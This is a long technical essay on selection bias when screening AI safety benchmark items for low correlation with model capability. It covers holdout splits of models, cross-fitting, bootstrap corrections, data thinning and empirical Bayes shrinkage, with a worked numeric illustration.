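In 1950, the psychologist Edward Cureton ridiculed validating a test on the same people whose results had determined its items. For each of 29 students, he threw 85 numbered tags on a table and counted every tag that landed face up as a correct answer. He then kept the tags whose landings agreed best with the students' grades. Among the same 29 students, scores on this "test" correlated with grades at 0.82, although the tags had no connection with the students. A safety benchmark builder selects items for a low correlation rather than a high one, but still can't judge them on the sample used to choose them.

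Neuroscientists had the same argument almost sixty years later, in 2009, when Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues published *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They warned against "double dipping", which is using the same data to select part of a dataset and then to analyse that part. They read all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 (42%) contained such an analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The researchers didn't conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and it also makes a published list of near-zero loadings look good.

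One of their demonstrations shows that splitting a dataset doesn't prevent selection bias if the selection has already used all the data. Volunteers looked at pictures while performing one of two judgement tasks, and the researchers tried to identify the task from patterns of brain activity. They picked the relevant voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) using all the scanning runs, and only then divided the runs into a training set and a test set. Accuracy exceeded 90%, against 50% for guessing, and the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. After they corrected the selection, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and for the task in the real data. Accuracy in identifying the type of picture fell to about 75% but remained significant.

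A builder would repeat this mistake by choosing 320 items with all 20 models and then splitting those models into two halves as a check. An item's loadings in the two halves average roughly its estimate from the full pool, so the average loading would be near 0.01 in both halves. The builder has to split the models before choosing the items.

### Dividing the pool

A builder with no spare models can set some aside as follows.

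1. Divide the pool at random into two parts, keeping close relatives, such as a model and its fine-tuned copies, in the same part.
2. Using only the first part, estimate every candidate item's loading and keep the items inside the keep band.
3. Using only the second part, compute the kept items' loadings and the total score's correlation with capability.
4. Swap the two parts and repeat steps 2 and 3.
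5. Repeat everything over many random divisions, and report the average result and its spread.

Holding out models leaves fewer to choose the items. In the illustration, choosing with ten models instead of 20 raises the kept items' average true loading from about 0.18 to about 0.24, so the builder evaluates a weaker selection than the one in the published benchmark. Holding out fewer models improves the selection but makes the evaluation worse. The table compares two ways of dividing the pool against the ideal case of having 20 additional models. It assumes that the kept items share traits other than capability to the same extent as before.

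| Models that choose | Models that judge | Average true loading of kept items | Total score and capability, population | Middle 95% of held-out results for the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.07 to 0.91 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.61 | −0.59 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 20 new models | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.80 |

A result from only five judging models is close to worthless. Splitting the models equally between selecting items and judging them is more informative, and its bias has a known direction. When the candidate items' loadings average well above zero, items selected using half the models depend more on capability than items selected using all of them, so 0.24 overstates the published benchmark's dependence on capability and 0.01 greatly understates it. The overstatement shrinks as the pool of models grows. With 100 models, selecting on half of them instead of all raises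 the average true loading only from 0.08 to 0.11.

A builder can divide 20 models into two equal halves in 92,378 ways. Averaging over many divisions removes the chance error from any particular division, but not the chance error from which 20 models are in the pool. If capability and the safety trait happen to correlate at −0.3 among the 20 models, they also correlate at about −0.3 on average in the judging halves. This lowers the safety items' estimated loadings both when the builder chooses the items and when the builder judges them. Only models from outside the pool can reveal such a chance correlation. The spread over divisions is not a standard error for the result, because every division reuses the same 20 models.

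Response noise shrinks held-out loadings as much as it shrinks the original ones. With one response per held-out model, the roughly 550 items kept in the earlier single-response example would have an average loading of only about 0.11, although their true average is 0.27. Noise hardly shrinks the other measure in step 3, the total score's correlation with capability, so that correlation is safer to report when there are few responses per model.

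### Splitting items, responses or models

A builder could split a benchmark's results by item, by model, or by response, since models often answer each item several times. Only splitting by model tests whether the benchmark's low capability loading will hold for new models.

Suppose the builder screens 1,000 of the 2,000 candidates, adjusts the keep band until the results look good, and then applies that band to the other 1,000. The second batch would yield about 160 kept items with estimated loadings averaging 0.01 and true loadings averaging 0.18, the same as the first batch. This check can show that a rule works equally well on new items, but it doesn't address the model-sampling error, because both batches used the same 20 models.

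Dividing the items is the right choice when the selection bias comes from the particular questions used. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. The model is fixed, and the winning prompt scores well partly because it happens to suit those questions, so the paper's method chooses the prompt on some questions and scores it on others. In the builder's screen, the bias comes from the particular models used, so the models should be divided instead.

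The builder can also split repeated responses. If a model passed an item in seven of ten responses, the builder can randomly divide the ten into two groups of five, which might contain four passes and three. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* that for a binomial count like this one, the two groups' pass counts are independent and have the same underlying pass rate. The general method, called data thinning, works for any distribution in which independent parts add up to a total of the same type. It can't split a single pass-or-fail response, so it doesn't work for datasets with one response per model and item.

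Thinning the responses removes the selection error caused by response noise, but both piles still come from the same 20 models. In the illustration, where response noise is negligible, the two piles would give nearly identical pass rates, so items chosen on one pile would look just as flat on the other.

A builder could also thin the estimated loadings. On Fisher's z scale, an estimate from 20 models is roughly normal with a variance of 1/17. Neufeld and colleagues split normal data by halving the estimate and adding random noise with a quarter of that variance. This gives one part, and subtracting it from the original estimate gives the other. Doubling each part produces two independent estimates, each about as noisy as one from 11 or 12 models. The builder can then choose items on one estimate and judge them on the other without dividing the models.

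This method handles model-sampling error, but it estimates the size of that error with Fisher's formula, which understates it when many of the models are related. Neufeld and colleagues show that when the assumed variance is too small, the two parts are positively correlated, so the judging part is again biased in favour of the chosen items. Errors are also correlated between items, and the added noise must have the same correlations, which the builder would have to know for 2,000 items. If the builder adds separate noise to each item instead, a chance correlation between capability and safety in the pool affects both parts equally.

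Thinning can work better than dividing the models when one model carries most of the information. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a regression with 42 observations, one of which carried most of the information. Dividing the observations did worse than thinning because one of the two parts always had very little information. A pool with one model far weaker than the rest has the same problem, because the half containing that model would have a much wider range of capability than the other half. A builder can reduce the imbalance by ranking the models by capability, pairing neighbours and putting one of each pair in each half. Closely related models still have to stay in the same half, even if they are neighbours in the ranking.

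### Cross-fitting and items that pass twice

Cross-fitting swaps the two parts, so that every model helps to choose items once and to judge them once. This uses the whole pool for judging, but it judges two different selections. In the illustration, each half of ten models would keep about 290 of the 2,000 candidate items, and the two sets would share only about 47, compared with about 42 if both were drawn at random. The cross-fitted result therefore describes the builder's procedure when applied to ten models, not the set the builder publishes after screening with all 20.

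Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. They estimate the score to expect from the process of searching for a prompt and then using the winner, which differs from the score of the particular prompt that won. A builder who reports a cross-fitted loading should likewise describe it as a property of the screen.

Keeping only the 47 items that passed in both halves would discard about 85% of the benchmark without improving it. In the illustration, the true loadings of those items would average about 0.19, slightly worse than the 0.18 of the 320 items chosen with the full pool, and about 25% of them would be flat, compared with 26%. The two halves contain the same 20 models as the full pool, so passing twice adds no information about an item. Because both halves would have helped choose the items, the estimates would be near zero in both, and no held-out models would be left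 to measure the error with.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a double screen of this kind. They generated 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, with 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 held out. They kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same direction and exceeded a minimum size in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. No classifier can do better than 50% on a random label. Theirs scored over 63% on the training set, and also on the held-out set because they had used it to select the variables.

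### Repeated use of the same held-out models

A builder who checks a held-out result, changes the benchmark and checks again is also selecting on the held-out models, only more slowly. Suppose a version's total score correlates with capability at 0.56 in the population. On 20 held-out models, its correlation would fall below 0.40, the level Ren and colleagues treated as low, about one time in five. If the builder tried five such versions with independent errors, at least one would fall below 0.40 about two times in three. Real versions would share many items, so their errors would be related and the builder would have fewer effective tries, but each new version would still raise the probability of getting a low correlation by chance.

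Dwork and colleagues bound how much reusing held-out data can raise the chance of error. If the answers a user has already received from the data can be written in k bits, the probability that the next check gives a misleading result is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. Five yes-or-no answers could therefore raise an error probability of 1% to as much as 32%. Exact correlations take many more bits to write, so the bound is much looser for them.

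They also propose Thresholdout, a way to reuse held-out data safely. The user submits a training result, and the algorithm compares it with the held-out result. If the two are close, the user learns only that they agree; otherwise, the user receives the held-out value with random noise added. In the simulation with random labels, this prevented the false gain in accuracy. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter version that answers only yes or no and can test a wider class of hypotheses.

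These methods were designed for much larger datasets. For averages of quantities between 0 and 1, the simpler of Dwork and colleagues' two guarantees requires at least ln(6/0.05)/0.10², or about 480, held-out cases to keep the error below 0.10 with 95% confidence. A loading isn't such an average, so 480 is only a rough guide, but no builder has that many spare models. With 20 held-out models, the workable rule is to fix the keep band and every other choice in advance and look at the held-out result once.

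### Current practice

Two recent studies on shortening safety benchmarks chose items with some models and judged them on others. Zhang and colleagues divided questions instead.

| Study | What each division splits | Part that chooses | Part that judges | Random divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | models | 75% | 25% | 20 |
| *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* | models | 19 to 72 models | 10 models | 70 to 100 |
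| Zhang and colleagues | benchmark questions | half | half | 10 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues wanted a short test that reproduces the full benchmark's scores. On held-out models, their three 25-item tests had average errors of 0.047 for refusal strictness, 0.041 for truthfulness and 0.065 for contextual harm. The errors for 100 random sets of items of the same length and composition were 0.062, 0.048 and 0.067. Selecting the items therefore helped substantially for refusal strictness and hardly at all for contextual harm, which the selected tests' errors alone would not have shown.

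A builder needs the same baseline, the average loading of randomly chosen candidates. In the illustration, items chosen with ten models have an average true loading of 0.24, compared with 0.30 for random candidates. Without the 0.30 figure, a builder who measured 0.24 on held-out models couldn't tell how much selection had lowered the loading.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* used 29 to 82 models per benchmark and always held out ten. It measured how well the ranking of those ten models on a few items matched their ranking on the full benchmark. Ten models are enough to confirm a correlation near 0.9, but a loading estimated from ten models in a single split would have a standard error of 0.38. For the benchmarks with the fewest models, averaging over up to 100 splits helps less than the same number of independent test sets would, because with only 29 models, each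 one is in the test set in about a third of the splits.

Both studies split their models at random without regard to family. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' pool includes 36 Qwen models, two of them versions of Qwen-Plus, so a random split will often put near-copies on opposite sides. Held-out results are then likely to look better than they would for an unrelated model. Neither study measured how much its chosen items depend on capability, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their full response data. A researcher who added a capability score for each model could run the builder's check on real items, with up to 96 models in each half.

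Zhang and colleagues compared ways of reporting the best prompt's score on mathematics and law questions, using 11 models, two search methods and four budgets. On the mathematics questions with random search, the best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was 3.06 percentage points too high on average. Splitting the questions once, with one part for selecting the prompt and the other for scoring it, reduced the excess to 1.48 points. Averaging over ten splits gave smaller errors than a single split in three of the four combinations of subject and search method. Their reference value follows their own rule, which gives every prompt a weight that rises smoothly with its score, so part of the other methods' excess comes from the difference in rules rather than from error.

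They prefer smooth weights because small changes in the data can reverse a choice between near-equal candidates. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when they picked a single winner, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with smooth weights. A keep band has a similar hard cutoff, since it keeps an item with an estimate of 0.099 and drops one with 0.101. Many items lie near the cutoff, so the selection changes considerably from one division to the next.

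Even a careful split of current models doesn't test the benchmark on future ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the same items will stay informative as new models appear. A builder can come closer to such a test by choosing items with older models and holding out the most recently released ones. But the newest models tend to be similar in capability, which lowers every loading even if pass rates rise just as steeply with capability. The builder should therefore compare slopes as well as loadings. Otherwise, the benchmark may seem less related to capability only because the held-out models are so alike.

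## What can resampling the models reveal?

A builder with only 20 models loses a lot of data by holding some out. The bootstrap estimates error without setting any models aside. The builder would ideally draw many new pools of 20 models and see how much the results vary, but there is only one pool, so the bootstrap uses it as a stand-in for the population. The builder picks a model from the pool at random, records its results, puts it back, and repeats until there are 20 entries, which together form a resample. Some models appear in it two or three times and others not at all. Each model has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power 20) of never being picked, so a resample contains about 13 different models on average and leaves out about seven. The builder recomputes the statistic of interest on each of a few thousand resamples, and the spread of those values approximates the spread between real pools.

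What the builder learns from resampling the models depends heavily on whether each resample repeats the item selection or only recomputes the loadings of the items already chosen.

### Resampling with the items already chosen

Suppose the builder recomputes the loadings of the 320 kept items in the running illustration on every resample, without repeating the selection. For an item with an estimated loading of 0.05, the resampled loadings scatter around 0.05, and 95% of them lie between about −0.40 and 0.48, close to the interval from Fisher's formula.

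The average loading of all 320 items is 0.01 in the pool. If the items share as much error as before, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.06 over resamples, which gives a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.13. The true average, 0.18, is outside this interval. The total score's correlation with capability is 0.03 in the pool, with an interval from about −0.42 to 0.47. The population value, 0.56, is again outside the interval.

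These intervals are centred on the biased estimates because every resample consists of models that helped to choose the items. The resampling measures how far an estimate would move if the mix of models changed, but not how far selection has already moved it. More resamples make the ends of the interval more stable but do not move its centre.

The same calculation is sound if researchers decide what to test before seeing the results. Desai and colleagues drew 5,000 resamples to test whether some benchmarks correlate better with a concept other than the one they are meant to measure, and they tested only benchmarks they had suspected of this in advance.

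### Repeating the whole selection

To measure the selection bias, the builder has to repeat the selection on every resample.

1. Draw a resample of 20 models from the pool.
2. Estimate the loadings of all 2,000 candidates on the resample and keep the items inside the keep band.
3. Compute the average loading of those items on the resample, and again on the models that the resample left out.
4. Repeat many times and average the difference between the two figures.

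In the illustration, each resample keeps about 300 items, whose loadings average about 0.01 on the resample and about 0.23 on the left-out models. The measured bias is therefore about 0.22, which overstates the published benchmark's real bias of 0.17. Repeated models add no information, so a resample with 13 different models is about as precise as a pool of ten or eleven, and selecting items with it gives worse items than selecting with the full pool.

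The builder could instead re-score each resample's items on all 20 original models. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a correction of this kind for experiments that compare treatments. For each resample, the bias is the difference between the best treatment's average in that resample and the same treatment's average in the original data.

In the illustration, re-scoring on the original pool understates the bias. The 13 or so models in the resample also belong to the original pool, so the re-scoring isn't independent of the choice of items. The correction also treats the 2,000 estimated loadings as the true ones. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.31, against 0.20 for the true loadings, so the items' loadings appear to differ more than they really do.

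| How the builder judges the kept items | Average loading |
|---|---|
| On the selection models | 0.01 |
| Bootstrap correction, re-scoring on the full pool | 0.12 |
| Bootstrap, re-scoring on the left-out models | 0.23 |
| True value in the population | 0.18 |

The true value lies between the two bootstrap figures here, and under the illustration's assumptions it always does. Selection hides part of the distance between the kept items' estimates and the candidates' average. With t² for the variance of the true loadings and s² for the variance of the error, that part is

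s² / (t² + s²)

Re-scoring on the full pool gives a smaller fraction, s² / (t² + 2s²), and re-scoring on the left-out models gives a larger one, 2s² / (t² + 2s²). In the illustration, the three fractions are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.75, so a builder could report both bootstrap figures as a rough range. This derivation assumes normal errors of equal size, and nobody appears to have tested it on real benchmark data.

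As with split pools, neither figure reveals a chance correlation between capability and safety in the pool as a whole.

### Selection frequency

Repeating the selection also gives each item a selection frequency, the share of resamples in which the screen keeps it. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed choosing variables for statistical models by this kind of frequency, a method they called stability selection. A builder might hope that truly flat items pass in most resamples and that items originally kept by chance pass in few.

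With 20 models, the frequencies barely distinguish one item from another. The next table gives these frequencies for several estimated loadings, assuming that resampled loadings scatter around the estimate with the standard error from Fisher's formula.

| Estimated loading | Selection frequency, 20 models | Chance that the item is flat, 20 models | Selection frequency, 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
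| −0.44 | 7% | 48% | 0% |
| 0 | 32% | 27% | 84% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 16% | 9% | under 1% |
| 0.50 | 4% | 3% | 0% |

An item with an estimated loading of zero passes again in only 32% of resamples, and an item with an estimate of 0.30, the average of all the candidates, passes in 16%. A rule requiring items to pass in most resamples would therefore keep no items. The pool would need about 49 models for an item with an estimate of zero to pass in half of resamples.

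The items most likely to be flat have estimates near −0.44, but they pass in only 7% of resamples. Under these assumptions, the selection frequency depends only on the estimate and the size of the pool, so it gives the builder no new information. An item with an estimate of zero usually has a higher true loading because of the candidates' average, which the selection frequency doesn't take into account.

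In real data, how often an item passes across resamples can add a little information to its estimate. If the estimate is near zero only because of one unusual model, it will jump whenever a resample omits that model, and the item will pass less often than the estimate suggests. Two items with the same estimate can therefore pass at different frequencies, and the builder could examine the less stable one by hand.

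The frequencies also show how arbitrary the published list is. A typical resample's list of 300 would include only about 100 of the 320 kept items, compared with about 48 if both lists were drawn at random from the 2,000 candidates.

Model leaderboards look similarly unsettled under resampling. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, resampled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and counted how often each of 173 systems came first. The two systems tied for the lead came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the next system did in 26.4%. Based on the range of ranks each system occupied, the paper places 13 systems in a leading tier whose order the benchmark can't determine.

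A builder could use the same method to check screens for other qualities. *Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses AI agents to build tests for robots, drones and other embodied systems. As an auxiliary check on new items, it collects models' responses and fits an item-response model to them. On a 1,000-item drone benchmark, 49.4% of the items had high discrimination (a fitted value of at least 0.7) with this check, compared with 36.7% without it. Part of that gain would be selection error if the same models' responses were used both to diagnose the items and to grade the finished set. Repeating the diagnosis on resampled models and grading the items on the left-out ones would show how much. But the study evaluates only 11 models, and a resample of 11 would contain about seven different ones, which is very few for fitting a discrimination to each item.

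### Few models and a sharp edge

Small pools of models cause another problem when items are scored pass or fail. Suppose 19 of 20 models pass a refusal item and one fails, with one response per model. In the 36% of resamples that omit the failing model, every sampled model passes, so the item doesn't correlate with anything and can't be selected. In the other resamples, every left-out model passes, so the item's loading can't be checked on them. The builder therefore can never select this item and check it in the same resample. Such items are probably common in refusal benchmarks, where average pass rates are often above 0.9. The total score avoids most of this problem because it usually varies among the left-out models even when single items don't.

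The hard edge of the keep band makes resampled selection frequencies unreliable at any pool size. Even with several thousand models, an item with a true loading of exactly 0.10 would have an estimate inside the band in only half of fresh pools, so its selection frequency should be 50%. But if the builder's estimate falls one standard error inside the band, the item passes in 84% of resamples, and if it falls one standard error outside, in 16%. Across pools, the frequency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Adding models doesn't help, because the estimate's distance from the edge and the spread of the resampled loadings shrink at the same rate.

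Berman and his co-authors analyse a milder case, the larger of two averages, which changes smoothly as the averages change except for a kink where they are equal. They note that this kink alone makes the ordinary bootstrap inconsistent, meaning it fails to approach the right answer however much data there is. The keep band has a jump instead of a kink, but the jump matters less for the average loading of hundreds of kept items, because only items near an edge are affected and their errors partly cancel.

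Related models make the effective pool even smaller. If the builder resamples single models, a left-out model may have a close relative in the resample, which makes the check on the left-out models too favourable. Resampling whole families, as Desai and colleagues did, avoids this but leaves fewer units to draw from. In an agent-safety audit with 22 models from nine developers, a resample of developers would include only about six different developers.

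Xu and colleagues show that resampling can become unstable with few groups. On SWE-bench Verified, they repeated their analysis but resampled all tasks from the same code repository together, which left 12 groups. The estimated inflation of the top score rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 percentage points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 systems to four. On a telecom customer-service benchmark with only three groups, the estimated inflation rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, a result they treat only as a sensitivity check.

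### Drawing fewer than the full number

The usual remedy for the kink is to draw smaller resamples. In the m-out-of-n bootstrap, each resample has m entries instead of n. Suppose two models on a leaderboard are truly equal, but one leads by a small margin by chance. The ordinary bootstrap treats that margin as a real difference, so it underestimates how much of the lead is due to chance. Smaller resamples vary more, enough to hide the accidental margin but not a large, real gap.

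Xu and colleagues apply the method to leaderboards. From a benchmark of N tasks, they draw m tasks with replacement, rank the models on them, and compare the top-ranked model's score on the resample with its score on all N tasks. The average difference over many resamples is the inflation for a benchmark of m tasks, which they multiply by √(m/N) to get the inflation for the full benchmark. They set m to N^0.9, rounded down, so m is 268 when N is 500.

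In the first of two tests of the correction, they split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and re-scored them on the other. The top model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average before the correction and by 0.73 afterwards. For ranks two to five, the correction removed about half of the error. Results for single benchmarks varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. Two benchmarks had only 50 tasks, or 25 in each half. On one, the error fell from 7.83 points to 3.22, and on the other, it went from 4.35 points too high to 1.59 too low.

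The second test used 100 simulated benchmarks with known true scores, modeled on SWE-bench Verified. The top score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this to 0.21, and the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. Splitting the tasks reduced it to 0.06, but its corrections varied more from one benchmark to another, so its typical error was slightly larger (1.64 points against 1.55).

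The correction can also be too large. In an example with two models whose true scores were 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the better model almost always scored higher, and its score was inflated by less than 0.01 points. The correction still subtracted 0.18 points, and it subtracted 0.82 when m was only 41.

Berman and colleagues found overshooting in small experiments, which are closer in size to a builder's pool. They simulated 20,000 experiments per condition, each comparing two treatments on 20 to 100 people. When the treatments were equal or nearly so, the uncorrected estimate for the winner was too high, but resampling with a small m made it too low. Cross-fitting had almost no bias in these cases. When one treatment was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate did best. They conclude that there is not yet a theory for choosing the best m.

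Simulations by Xu and colleagues suggest that a general rule for choosing m is hard to find because the best m depends on the true differences among the models, which the analyst doesn't know. With 100 equally good models, their default m gave a typical error about 50% larger than the best m did. When the models' scores were spread over a wide range, larger values of m did better and the default was close to the best. Xu and colleagues also warn that the correction can leave some bias or overshoot when real differences are about as large as the noise. This is the case in the running illustration, where the true loadings have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the error has one of 0.24.

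Both studies concern picking the highest score, while the builder keeps every item whose estimated loading lies in a band around zero. The scaling factor √(m/N) is correct when the leading models are tied, but the 2,000 candidate items are not tied, and there are 100 times as many of them as there are models. In a rough calculation for the illustration, resamples of 14 models (20 to the power 0.9) give a corrected average loading of about 0.13, and resamples of ten give about the same. That is barely closer to the true average of 0.18 than the ordinary bootstrap's 0.12.

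### Planting known loadings

A builder can also test the screen with a parametric simulation, which generates data from an explicit formula instead of from the pool itself, so the true loadings are known. Xu and colleagues used this kind of simulation for leaderboards. They fitted a formula that gave each model an ability and each task a difficulty to real results, then generated new benchmarks from it.

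The leaderboard simulation keeps the models fixed and draws new tasks, because the chance variation in a leaderboard comes from the choice of tasks. A benchmark builder has to keep the items fixed and draw new models in each run, since the simulation would otherwise include response noise but no model-sampling error.

The data that Desai and colleagues released would be suitable to imitate, since they include results for the same 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks.

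1. Compute capability scores from the capability benchmarks and note how they are distributed.
2. Write the probability that a model passes an item as an S-shaped (logistic) function of three terms: the item's easiness, the model's capability times a coefficient, and the model's safety trait times another coefficient.
3. Choose the easiness values and safety coefficients so that simulated pass rates and correlations between items resemble the real ones.
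4. Choose each item's capability coefficient to produce the loading the builder wants to plant. A coefficient is not itself a loading, so the builder simulates a very large number of models to find the loading it produces.
5. Draw 20 new models, simulate their responses, run the screen, and count how many kept items have planted loadings outside the margin.
6. Repeat the fifth step many times with new models.

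The answer depends on the loadings the builder plants. The next table shows the illustration with different standard deviations for these loadings and the same mean of 0.30.

| Standard deviation of planted loadings | Standard deviation of estimated loadings | Items kept | Average planted loading of kept items | False flat proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 320 | 0.26 | 95% |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 320 | 0.18 | 74% |
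| 0.30 | 0.39 | 300 | 0.12 | 67% |

The builder can use the spread of the estimated loadings to judge which row applies, but not the number of items kept, which is nearly the same in every row. If the 2,000 real estimates have a standard deviation near 0.31, the first and last rows don't fit. The spread is uncertain, though, because errors that many items share can widen or narrow it from pool to pool.

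The builder can also use the simulated data to test the corrections. For each simulated pool, the builder can run the full-procedure bootstrap and check whether the true average, known from the planted loadings, lies between the bootstrap's figures. Xu and colleagues compared their corrections this way, applying all of them to the same 100 simulated benchmarks so that chance differences between benchmarks didn't affect the comparison.

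The builder must include the shared safety trait in the simulation. Without it, every item's error would be independent, and the simulation would understate how much the average loading and the false flat proportion vary from pool to pool.

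## Does shrinking the estimates repair the selection?

To run a simulation like the one just described, the builder has to guess how the true loadings are distributed, and the only evidence is the estimates themselves. Shrinkage uses the estimates directly, moving each one toward a common centre by an amount that depends on its noise. With thousands of items, the builder can work out the centre and the amounts from the data, a method called empirical Bayes. In the running illustration, this raises the kept items' reported average loading from 0.01 to 0.18, the true figure, without setting any models aside. But it doesn't identify the flat items, and the result is accurate only if the centre is.

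### Estimating the centre and the spread

The steps are as follows, with the values from the illustration.

1. Average the estimated loadings of all 2,000 candidates. The average is 0.30.
2. Compute the variance of the estimates, which is 0.099.
3. Subtract the error variance, which Fisher's formula puts at 1/17, or 0.059, for 20 models. The remainder, 0.040, estimates the variance of the true loadings.
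4. Divide the remainder by the total to get the factor B, which is 0.40.
5. Replace each estimate x with 0.30 + 0.40 × (x − 0.30).

Shrinking changes an estimate of zero to 0.18 and an estimate of 0.50 to 0.38. Strictly, the builder should shrink the estimates on Fisher's z scale and convert back, but the difference is small for loadings this size.

If the items' errors were independent, 2,000 items would give precise estimates of both quantities, with standard errors of 0.007 for the average and 0.003 for the variance of the true loadings. In a small or homogeneous set of candidates, the subtraction in step 3 can give a negative variance. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* describes the standard remedy of setting the variance to zero. Every item then gets the average loading, which means the data can't be used to distinguish the items.

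The builder has to include the dropped items in steps 1 and 2. The published loadings of the 320 kept items average 0.01 and have a variance of 0.003, far less than the error variance, so a reader who applied the same steps to these items alone would give every item a loading of 0.01. A builder who publishes only the kept items therefore leaves out information that others need to correct the loadings.

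If responses are noisy, the shrunken estimates also need to be corrected for that noise. In the earlier example with one response per model, the estimates averaged 0.12 because noise had reduced them to 0.4 of their true size. Shrinking the kept items' estimates toward 0.12 gives an average of 0.11, and dividing by 0.4 then gives 0.27, their true average. The builder needs repeated responses to estimate the 0.4.

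### Tweedie's formula

The straight-line rule in step 5 is exact only if the true loadings are normally distributed. A more general rule needs no assumption about their distribution. Write f(x) for the density of the estimates over all candidates, which is a smoothed histogram, and s² for the error variance. If the errors are normal, an item's expected true loading is

x + s² × (slope of ln f at x)

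In the illustration, the slope at an estimate of zero is 0.30/0.099, or 3.04. Multiplying it by 0.059 gives 0.18, as before. The slope is positive because there are more estimates just above zero than just below it.

This is Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins reported in 1956 and credited to M. Tweedie. *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) notes that Dyson had already published the correction in 1926. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* made it a popular tool for correcting selected estimates, and geneticists now use it on variants chosen for their large effects. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, they first divide the range of estimates into intervals of equal width. They then count the estimates in each interval, fit a smooth curve to the logarithms of the counts and find its slope.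 If the curve is a parabola, the formula reduces to the straight-line rule.

*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) objects, however, that the formula describes a real average only if some distribution of true values, blurred by the noise, could have produced the fitted curve. A fitted curve can fail this condition if its logarithm bends downward more sharply than blurring allows. The formula can then give an item with a higher estimate a lower corrected loading than its neighbour, which can't be right when both have the same noise.

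The slope is also hard to estimate where there are few items. In the illustration, hundreds of the 2,000 estimates lie near zero, but only about 19 lie below −0.44, the value at which an item is most likely to be flat. An error of 1 in the slope changes a corrected loading by 0.059.

### Shrinking toward zero makes matters worse

Many common methods shrink estimates toward zero instead of toward their average. Ridge regression, in its simplest form, multiplies every estimate by a constant below 1. The lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each estimate and sets the smallest ones to zero. Using either method amounts to assuming in advance that the true values centre on zero.

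Suppose the builder in the illustration makes this assumption and estimates only the spread. The average squared estimate is 0.30² + 0.099, or 0.189. Subtracting the error variance leaves 0.130, so the shrinkage factor is 0.130/0.189, or 0.69. An estimate of 0.145 now shrinks to a loading of 0.10, which widens the effective keep band from 0.10 to 0.145 on each side of zero. The builder keeps about 465 items instead of 320, and false flats rise from about 235 to about 345. The published loadings would average 0.01, while the true loadings of the same items would average 0.19.

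The lasso can do more damage. If it subtracted 0.10 from the size of each estimate, all of the about 640 items with estimates between −0.20 and 0.20 would fall in the band.

Shrinking toward zero reduces the average error over a whole set of estimates. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains this through Stein's paradox. For three or more quantities, even unrelated ones, pulling the sample averages toward zero or toward their common mean gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving them alone. That guarantee applies to the total over all the quantities, not to a subset chosen for being near zero. The next table compares the centres in the illustration.

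| Centre | Corrected loading at an estimate of zero | Average squared error, all 2,000 items | Average squared error, the 320 kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.040 | 0.055 |
| Candidates' average | 0.18 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Shrinking the estimated loadings toward zero cuts their error by about a third across all candidate items but doesn't reduce it for the kept items. Most of the improvement comes from items with high estimates, which the builder has already dropped.

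The same risk arises with more flexible software. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) introduced adaptive shrinkage, which takes an estimate and a standard error for each item and fits a single-peaked distribution of true effects. The peak is at zero by default, but the user can have the program estimate its position. A builder should use that option whenever the candidates' average isn't near zero.

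A second default, which favours the largest share of exactly zero effects that the data allow, also works against the builder. Geneticists want this caution because the risky claim for them is that an effect exists, but a builder claims that items are flat, so the setting favours the builder's risky claim. In simulations with many small effects, Stephens found that bounds meant to hold 95% of the time held only 87% to 90% of the time, which he attributes to this setting pulling estimates too far toward zero. Users can turn the setting off.

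He also shows why the share of zeros is hard to estimate. In one simulation with no zero effects, the three existing methods he tested treated nearly all the results close to zero as coming from zero effects. The data can put an upper limit on the share of effects that are zero, but can't rule out that every effect is tiny and none is zero. The question is a little easier for flat items because they are defined with a margin, but a margin of 0.10 is small compared with an error of 0.24.

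### Which items should the builder keep?

When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps their order and gives items with the same estimate the same corrected loading. Any selection rule based on corrected loadings is therefore equivalent to some rule based on the original estimates, so shrinkage adds no evidence for choosing between items. It mainly corrects the loadings that the builder reports.

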